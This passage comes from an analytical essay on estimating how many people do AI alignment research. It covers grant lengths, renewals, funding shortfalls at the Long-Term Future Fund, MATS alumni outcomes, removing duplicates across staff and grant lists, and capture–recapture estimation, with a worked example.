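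Survey questions should ask about a fixed date and about hours, because anyone who still feels attached to the field may answer yes to "Do you work on AI safety?" Four questions are enough: whether the person was doing alignment research on that date, how many hours they spent on it in the last normal week, who paid for that time, and when the funding ends. Alumni can often answer the last question precisely. One alum, who went from AI Safety Camp to MATS and then to independent research, wrote in a comment on the camp's assessment that they had about eight and a half months of funding left.

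The results should keep "unknown" as a separate category. If 100 alumni include 50 with safety employers, 12 confirmed independents, 18 confirmed as inactive and 20 whom nobody could reach, the number of independents is between 12 and 32. Leaving out the 20 gives a single figure of 15% (12 of 80), but this assumes that they resemble the alumni who answered.

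## How short funding and career moves change the count over time

A list of last year's grantees or fellows goes out of date quickly because most of them had funding for only a few months. Some will have found another grant or a job, and others will have stopped doing alignment research. Tracking the number of independent researchers from year to year requires knowing how many people start, how long they stay and what they do next.

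### Starts, length and the number active

When people start at a steady rate, one multiplication gives the typical snapshot:

**Average number active = starts per year × average length in years**

If 120 people a year start six-month grants, about 60 are active on an average day. The funder's list of grants started that year has 120 people. A list of everyone active at any time in the year has about 180, because it also includes the 60 or so whose grants were already running on 1 January.

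The formula needs the mean grant length, because the median takes no account of how long the longest grants run. Among the LTFF's public alignment grants from January 2022 to April 2023, 70 have a stated length, or about 52 starts a year. Their mean length is roughly seven and a half months, so the formula gives 33 grants running at once. A direct count of those running on 1 January 2023 gave 37. Using the median length, six months, would give only 26.

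Long grants are also overrepresented in any count taken on a single date. Suppose half of the 120 grants last three months and half last a year. Then 75 people are active at once, and 60 of them have year-long grants. A survey of people active on one date will therefore mostly reach those with the most secure funding.

The number of fellows in a programme with fixed cohorts is rarely near its yearly average. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. If each had 120 fellows, with two lasting 12 weeks and one lasting 10, the main programme would have 120 fellows during a cohort and none between cohorts. Its average over the year would be about 78, up from 55 with two 12-week cohorts.

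Extensions are spread more evenly over the year. If three-quarters of those 360 fellows a year stayed on for nine months, about 200 people would be on extensions at any time, more than twice the average number in the main programme.

### Renewals and unpaid gaps

Suppose the funder still awards 120 six-month grants a year, but some go to people who have already had one.

| What grantees do | Active on an average day | Different people active during the year |
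|---|---|---|
| Hold one grant each | 60 | 180 |
| Renew once, with no gap | 60 | 120 |
| Renew every time, with no gap | 60 | 60 |
| Renew once, after working unpaid for three months | 75 | 135 |

Renewals don't affect the snapshot as long as the number of grants stays the same, but they can cut the yearly headcount by two-thirds. In the last row, 60 of the 75 active people have a grant and 15 are working without one, so the funder's records would include only the 60. If those 15 stopped work during the gap, the snapshot would fall back to 60, and an analyst comparing two dates could mistake the pause for a departure.

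Some people renew their funding many times. Bergal and colleagues list five grants from 2020 to 2023 to Alexander Turner or a team he led, ranging from $30,000 to $220,000. Counting each grant as a new entrant would count Turner five times.

Grants can also end early. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now also funds people to move full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. According to its *Career Transition Grants*, someone who finds a full-time job during the grant must return the remaining money. The agreed length is therefore a maximum, and using it in the formula will overstate the number of active grantees.

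### Moves between categories

A career move can change two counts in opposite directions while the number of people doing the research stays the same.

| Move | Independent researchers | Organisation-based count | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone new starts on a grant | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| A fellow finishes and carries on alone | +1 | 0, or −1 if it included fellows | 0 |
| A safety organisation hires an independent | −1 | +1 | 0 |
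| An independent founds an organisation | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| An independent stops | −1 | 0 | −1 |

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, the analysis of 647 LinkedIn profiles, found that 72 fellows (11%) did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, which suggests that people often use ERA as a step towards another programme.

When independent researchers start companies, their field can appear to grow more than it has. For example, if three independents start a company in a subfield with 20 employees and 10 independents, an organisation-based count rises from 20 to 23, or by 15%, although nobody has entered the field. If the company then hires two more independents and one engineer from outside the field, the count reaches 26, 30% above where it started, while the subfield has grown only from 30 people to 31.

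In the 2024 MATS survey, alumni credited the programme with helping to found Apollo Research, Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. One wrote that Apollo would not exist without it. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS said around 10% of its alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups, which is about 45 of 446.

The 45 founders are too few to explain most of the field's recorded growth. The technical staff on McAleese's lists rose by about 400 FTE between 2022 and 2025. Even if all 45 had been independent in 2022 and all their organisations were on the 2025 list, they would account for only about a ninth of the rise. Their hires could account for more, since some of them had probably been independent too.

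Existing employers also hire independent researchers. Linchuan Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of those whom the LTFF paid to work on sparse autoencoders, which are used to break a model's internal activity into understandable parts. Zhang wrote this in a report with colleagues and gave no names or numbers.

One person can pass through several categories in a few years. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes Alexandra Souly, who left a software job at Microsoft for a grant-funded master's degree, then interned at CHAI and joined the UK AI Security Institute. Another grantee, Bryce Cai, planned to move into technical AI safety research but took an internship and then a job at SecureBio, where he tests how well AI agents use biology software. An analyst could count Cai either as a hire in the safety field or as a loss to alignment research. The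 funder chose these people as success stories, so their cases show which moves happen but not how often.

### The MATS extension follow-up

Better evidence on what people do next comes from 36 fellows who did a MATS extension from April to July 2024. They generally paid for it with grants from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, so they were both fellows and grantees during that time. About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them.

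Of the 18 people, 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some related work, and three were doing none. MATS also reported that six (33%) were pursuing independent research. That figure comes from sorting the same 18 people by occupation, so it overlaps with the first two, and the three percentages add up to 116%.

| Occupation | People |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 |
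| PhD | 4 |
| Job at an established organisation | 3 |
| Unemployed | 3 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 |
| Co-founded a safety organisation | 1 |

This table is a reconstruction. MATS gives the share at "established orgs" as about 17% in one place and the share at technical safety organisations as 6% in another, possibly because only one of the three employers was a safety organisation. The total is 18 if we use the 17% figure and include the founder.

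The overlap affects the FTE count. If all six independents were doing safety research, at least two of them, and possibly all six, were full-time, because only four people in the group were doing less than full-time safety work. Half the group didn't answer, so the number of independents among the 36 could be anywhere from six to 24.

The three unemployed people may not all have stopped safety work either. MATS defined employment as any paid position, including a place on a paid programme. If the person building skills in industry was one of the three doing no safety work, then at least one of the unemployed people was doing unpaid safety work and should be counted as an independent.

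For some of the six, independence was probably temporary. In a survey near the end of the extension, almost all of the 16 fellows who responded hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so, though one person took a job outside safety at such a company. Several people were doing independent research while they looked for permanent work. By the time of a count a year later, they might have found jobs, remained independent, or left the field.

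Comparing plans with outcomes gives two observations of some of the same people, which is rare. A MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 received 123 replies, but the published analysis compares cohorts. In one of the older cohorts, 90% of respondents had received funding after the programme, compared with 22% in the newest. The cohorts contain different people, and the older one had had much longer to win a grant, so the difference doesn't show how individual careers progress. The categories are also unreliable, since the analysis puts 94% of the newest cohort at safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies. No published follow-up seems to have tracked the same fellows over several years.

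### The LTFF's shortage in 2023

The number of independent researchers can also change because a funder runs short of money. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average was above a threshold. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) gives the threshold as 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. Bergal and colleagues estimated that their higher standard at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year.

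Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. By 3 July 2023, the fund had just under $1 million left, about enough for one month, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its threshold.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's appeal for donations that August, Oliver Habryka wrote that many participants in the MATS fellowship had applied for money to continue research they had begun there, and that lack of funds was blocking good applications. The managers also described invented but typical grants they could make at different budgets. With $1 million for six months, they could pay someone with a machine learning doctorate to spend a year on interpretability. They would need a budget of about $5 million to also fund a recent master's graduate working with a senior researcher, and $10 million to add a junior software engineer who wanted to continue alignment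 research, so a shortage first removes people at the start of their careers.

A funding cut lowers a snapshot count gradually, because existing grantees keep their stipends. Suppose a fund starts ten six-month grants a month, so that 60 people are active, and then cuts new grants by 40% for three months. The number active falls by 20% to 48 over those three months, stays there for another three, and returns to 60 nine months after the cut began. The number of grants made that year falls by only 10%, from 120 to 108. If the fund makes the 12 delayed grants later that year, the yearly total doesn't fall.

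The worst of the real shortage was also brief. By 13 September 2023 the fund had raised $1.1 million, and matching donations from Open Philanthropy brought the total to $3.3 million. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the threshold peaked around then and had returned to roughly its early 2023 level by the time of their report.

Nobody seems to have published how many researchers stopped, and the 40% covered LTFF grants on every subject, not only alignment. At least one applicant didn't know that the fund was putting grants on hold, according to a reader of the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) report who had just spoken to them. The pause clearly reduced the number of people on LTFF stipends for a while, but it could have reduced the number doing research by much less.

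### Money for individuals in 2025 and 2026

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, reports that Manifund made 234 grants worth $6 million in 2025, not all of them to individuals. Its figure for the LTFF, about $3 million a year, is a guess.

Individuals could apply to more funders in 2026. *Closing the LTFF* noted that other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical safety and career transitions, areas that few other funders had once supported. The clearest example is BlueDot, which the bulletin expected to give $4 million in 2026, its first year of grantmaking. By November, according to BlueDot's *Grants*, it had awarded $5.3 million in 84 career transition grants alone.

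Those 84 grants average about $63,000. At the rough rate of $80,000 a year used earlier, they would pay for 66 person-years, although some recipients work on biosecurity or policy. BlueDot has also made 1,359 "rapid grants", but these average only about $3,200 and can pay for events and equipment, so counting each one as an independent researcher would greatly inflate the total.

An analyst using only the LTFF's records would see independent researchers disappear in late 2026, although many had simply changed funders. Any apparent fall this year needs checking against the newer programmes' records before anyone tries to explain it.

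### Telling hiring from exit

Suppose the number of independent researchers really falls from 100 one year to 80 the next, and ten of the 80 are new to the field. Then 30 people must have stopped working independently. The field gained ten people if safety organisations hired all 30, and lost 20 if all 30 left the field, but the count of independents is 80 in both cases.

Data on MATS alumni give some support to the optimistic reading, that people work independently for a while and then find employers. In the 2024 survey, which covered people who had finished at least several months earlier, more respondents had alignment jobs than were independent. In the extension group, contacted sooner after the programme, independents outnumbered people with jobs by two to one. However, the two groups are different people, and about half of each didn't reply.

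There probably aren't enough jobs for most fellows to move into staff positions. At published growth rates of 21 to 30% a year, organisations with about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff would add roughly 230 to 330 posts a year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats the projection that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish programmes in 2026, so there would be new posts for only about a tenth to a sixth of them. Vacancies left by departing staff would help, and many fellows are students or already have jobs, but most of the others will have to work independently, do another fellowship or leave the field.

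Employers described the same difficulty when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. They had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they hired people who needed little supervision, even when they had money for more staff. They also relied heavily on references from researchers they trusted, which makes a fellowship with a well-known mentor valuable. But about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 MATS cohort.

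The interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Some teams at leading AI companies said AI had already completely changed how they worked. These impressions come from a small number of interviews, mostly about technical roles, and don't measure what share of juniors fail to find work.

A hard job market can raise the number of independent researchers at first, because people who would prefer a job live on grants while they apply. The number falls later if they run out of money or patience. One alumnus in the 2024 MATS survey had been applying for safety jobs "for years" and found short-term grants too stressful. A rising count could therefore include many people who are close to leaving.

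To tell which reading is right, an analyst needs to follow named people, by repeating the look-up and survey a year later for everyone who was independent on one date. Growth in organisations' staff isn't enough evidence, because they might have hired from universities or ordinary technology companies. Asking organisations what their new staff did before would help check the results. Doctoral students need their own category, since someone who starts a PhD may no longer be counted as independent or as an organisation's staff, while continuing the same research.

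Funders may already have much of this information. Coefficient Giving asks grantees to report other income during the grant. BlueDot asks for weekly updates and a final report on what the person will do next, and it takes back unspent money when someone finds a full-time job. If both published how many grantees each year found safety jobs, found other jobs, won another grant or stopped, readers could compare how many were hired in safety with how many left the field, without learning anyone's name.

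## Removing duplicates and estimating who is missing

Adding together the names from staff pages, grant records and fellowship lists counts many people more than once and misses those who appear on none of them. Analysts need to match names correctly to remove the duplicates. They also need to do so to estimate how many people are missing, because the usual method starts from the number of people who appear on both of two lists.

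An analyst can double count by counting one person several times, counting the same working time twice because two sources paid for it, or entering the same organisation twice. Merging names corrects only the first of these mistakes.

### One person on several lists

The AI Safety Camp alum from an earlier section, who had eight and a half months of funding left, could be counted five times. After leaving a job, they spent four months studying and working on their camp project while taking an online introductory course in AI safety. They then did two phases of MATS, followed by about a year of independent research. The camp, the course, both MATS phases and at least one funder could each have a record of them.

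However, only the camp and the course ran at the same time, so this person would be on at most two current lists on any date. Choosing a count date and discarding the lists that weren't current then removes most of the repeats before anyone has to match names.

Small grants add more duplicate entries. The Long-Term Future Fund's table for 2022 and early 2023 lists Josiah Lopez-Wild twice, first for $2,500 for a computer to use on a summer fellowship at PIBBSS, an interdisciplinary programme, and later for $8,000 as a doctoral student. PIBBSS and his university could also have him on their lists.

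The best-documented correction of this kind is in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022). An early version had separate rows for people who wrote on the Alignment Forum and for the organisations where many of them worked. McAleese had taken care not to count people twice for writing on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, but hadn't checked whether the forum writers were also among the organisations' staff.

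Two days after publication, a reader named Thomas Kwa objected. Kwa looked at eight people who wrote top posts that year and found that six were employed by the Alignment Research Center, MIRI, Conjecture, DeepMind, MATS and Open Philanthropy. One was independent, and Kwa couldn't classify the last, who writes as nostalgebraist. Kwa concluded that McAleese had counted four or five of the eight twice, presumably because not every employer had its own row.

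McAleese replied on 2 October 2022 that the figure of 80 in the "Other" row came from checking each author. That row also replaced a separate row for independent researchers.

It is hard to tell how many people McAleese removed. The post lists about 80 recent forum authors, which would mean McAleese removed nobody. But in the formula beside that figure, 80 is the number who had posted exactly once, and the fitted curve implies about 115 authors in all. In that case, McAleese removed around 35 people, or three in ten. Kwa's sample suggested a much higher rate because well-known authors are more likely to have jobs in the field, so checking familiar names can overstate the duplication in a whole list.

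Academic affiliations caused a similar problem in the governance half of the estimate. Another reader noticed that one of five people listed by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was already in the count for a different Cambridge institute. McAleese then found 21 research fellows at the centre, many of whom also worked elsewhere, and eventually lowered the best estimate for the centre from 10 to 4 and the top of the range from 70 to 10.

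### Working time with two funders

The LTFF's $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy covered half of a two-year stipend. MIRI paid the other half, according to Bergal and colleagues. Counting Kosoy as both a full-time member of MIRI and a full-time LTFF grantee would turn one person into 2 FTE. This mistake is easy to make because the fund's table describes the grant only as a two-year stipend, while MIRI's half is mentioned in a longer write-up higher on the page.

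Alexander Turner's $31,500 top-up to a CHAI fellowship has to be counted differently, because it raised Turner's income without paying for additional hours. If an organisation-based count already includes Turner at CHAI, the grant adds nothing to the total. Kosoy's grant, by contrast, adds half an FTE if the figure for MIRI includes only the half of Kosoy's time that MIRI paid for.

Analysts can also count a fellow's time twice when a grant funds a programme extension. In March and April 2023 the LTFF gave Matt MacDermott $24,000 for a three-month MATS extension and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi $32,000 for a four-month one. An analyst who has already counted them from MATS's list of extension fellows should add nothing for the grants. David Udell, by contrast, received a year's funding to start after MATS. Udell counts once in a headcount, but the fellowship and the grant cover different months,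 so both belong in a total of person-years.

Team grants can hide overlaps. The fund's table lists only Turner for a $115,411 grant in March 2023, but according to the write-up, the grant included payments to five team members. The other four could also have been on a fellowship list or had grants of their own. A month later the fund approved a year of full-time pay for Turner. If the team project was still running when that stipend began, the two grants partly cover the same hours.

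### Organisations entered twice

The original table in McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. A reader asked whether one row was meant for the core team and the other for volunteers at Apart's hackathons. McAleese called the duplicate a mistake and promised to remove it. The corrected version has a single row with 30 FTE, so McAleese must have also revised the estimate.

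The table's last line wasn't updated after the correction. It still gives 70 organisations and 645 FTE, but the table now has 69 rows, which add up to 629 FTE. Anyone reusing a published table should add up the rows again.

Deleting every repeated name would undercount staff, because six organisations, including OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, are on both the technical and the non-technical list, presumably with different staff on each. Removing their second entries would take 75 FTE off the non-technical total. Duplicates are harder to find in rows that cover several programmes. One row covers the London Initiative for AI Safety "and related programs", while MATS, which has run extensions in London, has its own row, so some people may be counted in both.

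The same grant can also appear under both an organisation's name and its founder's. Bergal and colleagues describe a $195,000 grant to Leap Laboratories in their write-ups, then list it under the founder, Jessica Rumbelow, in a table further down the page. Copying both parts of the page into a spreadsheet would count the grant twice.

### How much fellowship lists overlap

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the best public data on how often people do more than one programme. Of the 647 people in its LinkedIn analysis, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 had done both. The 647 people therefore held at least 799 fellowship places, and adding up complete lists of participants would overstate the headcount by at least 23%.

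The real excess is probably larger, because the analyst thinks people are much less likely to mention less competitive programmes on LinkedIn. But the 23% covers whole careers, so a count for one year would have fewer repeats. The analysis doesn't show how many repeats fall within the same year.

Another calculation from the same data gives a much smaller overlap. The analyst's table lists nine programmes, whose participant counts add up to 665. If 647 is the number of different people, only 18 entries are repeats. But the analyst's list of the ten strongest links between programmes includes 43 moves among those nine, 13 of them between GovAI and ERA. Anyone who did two of the programmes should be counted in both, so 43 moves should produce at least 43 repeats.

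The analyst may have counted some moves twice, once from each programme's records, but even if this happened as often as the numbers allow, at least 23 separate moves would remain. Some people must therefore be missing from the row of a programme they did. For example, the analyst reports nine links between GovAI and IAPS, but only four people in the IAPS row had done any other fellowship. Counting all four twice would give only eight links, so at least one person who did both is missing from the IAPS row.

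The gap of 18 therefore doesn't measure how much the lists overlap. The figure of 139 is safer to use, as a minimum number of people with more than one fellowship, but it combines very different programmes. Of the people from Talos, 32% had done another fellowship, compared with 5% from Tarbell, which trains journalists. For a count of alignment researchers, the first lists to compare with MATS's are those of SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA (a technical training course), which had 13, 9 and 7 links with MATS respectively.

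Some people also repeat the same programme. A commenter on the analysis found that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. Adding up cohort sizes would therefore recount about 12 people in a cohort of 120.

### How to match the records

Removing duplicates should leave one record per person, with one main affiliation on the count date and shares of working time that total at most one.

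1. Copy every entry from every list into one table, with the name, source, start and end dates, hours and research topic.
2. Merge the entries that belong to the same person.
3. Mark which entries were running on the count date.
4. Give each active person one main affiliation, which is whichever employer, programme or grant accounts for most of their alignment hours. In a tie, choose the employer.
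5. Write down the share of full-time work that each source pays for, and add any unpaid work.
6. If the shares add up to more than one, reduce them until they don't.
7. Before adding the result to an organisation-based count, take out the time that count already includes.

Assigning ties to the employer avoids counting people twice, because an organisation's published staff figure probably already includes them. Kosoy would be counted under MIRI in the headcount, with working time split equally between MIRI and the LTFF. Turner would be counted under CHAI, with all working time assigned to the fellowship and none to the supplement.

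Step 7 is often the hardest, because an organisation-based count usually gives a number without names. If the analyst can't find out whether MIRI's figure includes all of Kosoy's time or half of it, they can publish the total under each assumption.

Step 2 has to handle misspellings, longer versions of names and pseudonyms, as well as shortened first names like Max Kaufmann's. The LTFF's table has both Kaklmanos and Kaklamanos in one row, and both Lindner and Linder in another. Victor Warlop appears once under that name and once as Victor Warlop Piers de Raveschoot. A search for identical names would miss these variants, and it would never connect a pseudonym with the name on a staff page.

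A program that accepts looser matches can merge different people. In November 2022 the fund gave Matthias Georg Mayer and Johannes C. Mayer $24,000 each for six months of work on finding useful concepts for describing computational systems. They are two people, but their grants could be mistaken for one entered twice because the surname, date, amount, length and subject all match. Software can suggest matches, but a person should check each one against something more distinctive, such as a personal website or a publication. If a match remains doubtful, the headcount should be a range.

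Outsiders can't do all of this, because some lists are private. The LinkedIn analyst, for example, shares the full dataset only on individual request, since it contains personal information. Programmes and funders could do better by scrambling the email addresses on their lists in the same way and comparing the results. They would learn how many people appear on more than one list without exchanging readable lists, though anyone who used different addresses would still be counted more than once.

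### Estimating the people on no list

Once the lists are clean, their overlap can help estimate how many people are on neither. This method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back, and later checks what share of a second catch is marked. Statisticians have also used it to count people who are hard to list, such as drug users and homeless people, with two sets of records in place of the two catches.

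Suppose one list has 100 alignment researchers and another has 80, and 20 people are on both. The first list contains 20 of the 80 people on the second, or a quarter. If it also contains a quarter of all researchers, there must be 400 of them:

**Estimated total = people on list A × people on list B ÷ people on both = 100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400**

The two lists contain 160 different people, so about 240 are on neither. Because only 20 people are on both lists, the estimated total of about 400 is uncertain even if all the assumptions hold, with a 95% range of roughly 260 to 510.

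Nobody seems to have published an estimate like this for alignment researchers. The closest parallel in a related community is Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, which covered people involved in effective altruism. The survey had 926 respondents from the two most engaged groups and estimated that these were about 40% of all such people, which gives a total of 2,315. The 40% came from other evidence about who had responded, whereas capture–recapture gets the equivalent figure from a second list. The result is just as sensitive to that figure, since the total would be about 3,090 at 30% and about 1,850 at 50%.

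The most serious problem with estimating the number of alignment researchers from two overlapping lists is that being on one list makes a person more likely to be on the other. Bergal and colleagues report that many MATS fellows went on to receive LTFF grants for independent projects. Suppose there are 400 researchers, of whom 100 did MATS and 80 have LTFF grants. If the lists were unrelated, about 20 people would be on both. But if MATS gives people references and a project to propose, perhaps 40 of the 80 grants go to its alumni, and the estimate becomes 100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200, half the true number.

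The size of the error follows a simple rule:

**Estimate ÷ true total = share of all researchers with a grant ÷ share of MATS alumni with a grant**

In the example, that is 20% ÷ 40%, or one half. The rule can't correct a real estimate, since nobody knows the share of all researchers with a grant, but it shows whether the estimate is too high or too low. The link can reverse in a count for a single date. A fellow with a MATS stipend has little reason to hold an LTFF grant in the same weeks, so the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

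The estimate can also be too low when some people are more likely than others to appear on both lists, even if one list has no influence on the other. Suppose 200 well-connected researchers each have a 40% chance of being on either list, and 200 others have a 10% chance. Each list would then have 100 people, with about 34 on both, and the formula would give 294 instead of 400. Calculating each group separately gives the correct figure of 200 for each. Rethink Priorities allowed for a similar difference by assuming that its survey had reached a smaller share of less engaged people. However, splitting a small field this way leaves very few people in each overlap. In this example, only two of the less connected researchers are on both lists.

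Analysts can test for these problems with a third list. Suppose it contains 60 Alignment Forum authors, of whom 24 did MATS, 18 have LTFF grants and 12 are in both groups. The formula would give an estimate of 24 × 18 ÷ 12 = 36 authors, when there are 60. This gap would mean that the MATS and LTFF lists are linked, at least among people who write on the forum, and that an estimate for the whole field is probably too low.

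Missed matches, by contrast, push the estimate up. In the LTFF's table, eight alignment grants are described as going to people who had done, were doing or were about to do MATS. These grants went to 11 people, ten of them named. The table has 100 named alignment grantees, and MATS had about 157 alumni from its programmes up to summer 2023. With an overlap of ten, the formula gives 157 × 100 ÷ 10, or 1,570 researchers.

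That estimate is far too unreliable to use. Rumbelow's row doesn't mention MATS, although the write-up of the same grant does, so other rows probably omit it too. If careful matching found 30 MATS alumni among the 100 grantees, the estimate would fall to about 520.

Anonymous grantees can inflate the estimate. About a quarter of the LTFF's alignment grants have no public name. In the first example, if 20 of the 80 people on list B were anonymous, only about 15 of the 20 people on both lists could be matched by name. Treating every anonymous person as absent from list A raises the estimate to 100 × 80 ÷ 15, or 533. It is better to leave the anonymous people out of list B, which gives 100 × 60 ÷ 15 = 400. This works as long as people on list A are no more or less likely than others to ask for anonymity.

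The lists also need to cover the same period. If half the people on an old list have left the field, they can't appear on a new one, so the overlap is half what it should be and the estimate is twice the current number of researchers.

Capture–recapture estimates how many people like those on the lists are missing. Even when done carefully, it can't count people who could never be on either list, such as the postdoc from the first section.

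### Ten people on four lists

An invented example shows how far the possible totals can differ. An analyst counting researchers as of 1 April 2026 has four lists for that year: organisations' staff, participants in a full-time fellowship, grant recipients, and participants in a part-time camp that runs from January to April.

| Person | Lists | Situation on 1 April | Main affiliation | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
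| Ana | Staff | Full-time at a safety organisation | Organisation | 1 |
| Ben | Staff, grants | Half paid by an organisation, half by a grant | Organisation | 1 |
| Chloe | Staff, grants | Full-time in a university group, with a grant to top up her pay | Organisation | 1 |
| Dev | Fellowship, grants | On a full-time fellowship extension paid for by a grant | Fellowship | 1 |
| Emil | Camp, fellowship, grants | At the camp for ten hours a week; the fellowship and grant come later | Camp | 0.25 |
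| Fatima | Grants | Full-time independent researcher | Independent | 1 |
| Goran | Grants | Half-time independent researcher | Independent | 0.5 |
| Hana | Grants | Her grant starts in September | None yet | 0 |
| Ivo | Camp | At the camp for ten hours a week | Camp | 0.25 |
| June | Fellowship, staff | Starts a fellowship in the summer and a job in October | None yet | 0 |

The lists have 16 entries: four for staff, three for the fellowship, seven for grants and two for the camp. These entries represent ten people, which is the headcount for the year. Eight of them were active on 1 April, and together they were doing 6 FTE of work.

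Suppose the analyst wants to add independent researchers and fellows to a published count of organisations' staff. On 1 April, Dev, Emil, Fatima, Goran and Ivo were the only active people whose main affiliation was outside an organisation, and together they worked 3 FTE. If the organisation's own figure counts Ben as half-time, his grant adds another 0.5 FTE, for a total of 3.5. Counting each of the 12 entries on the fellowship, grant and camp lists as a full-time person would instead add 12 FTE.
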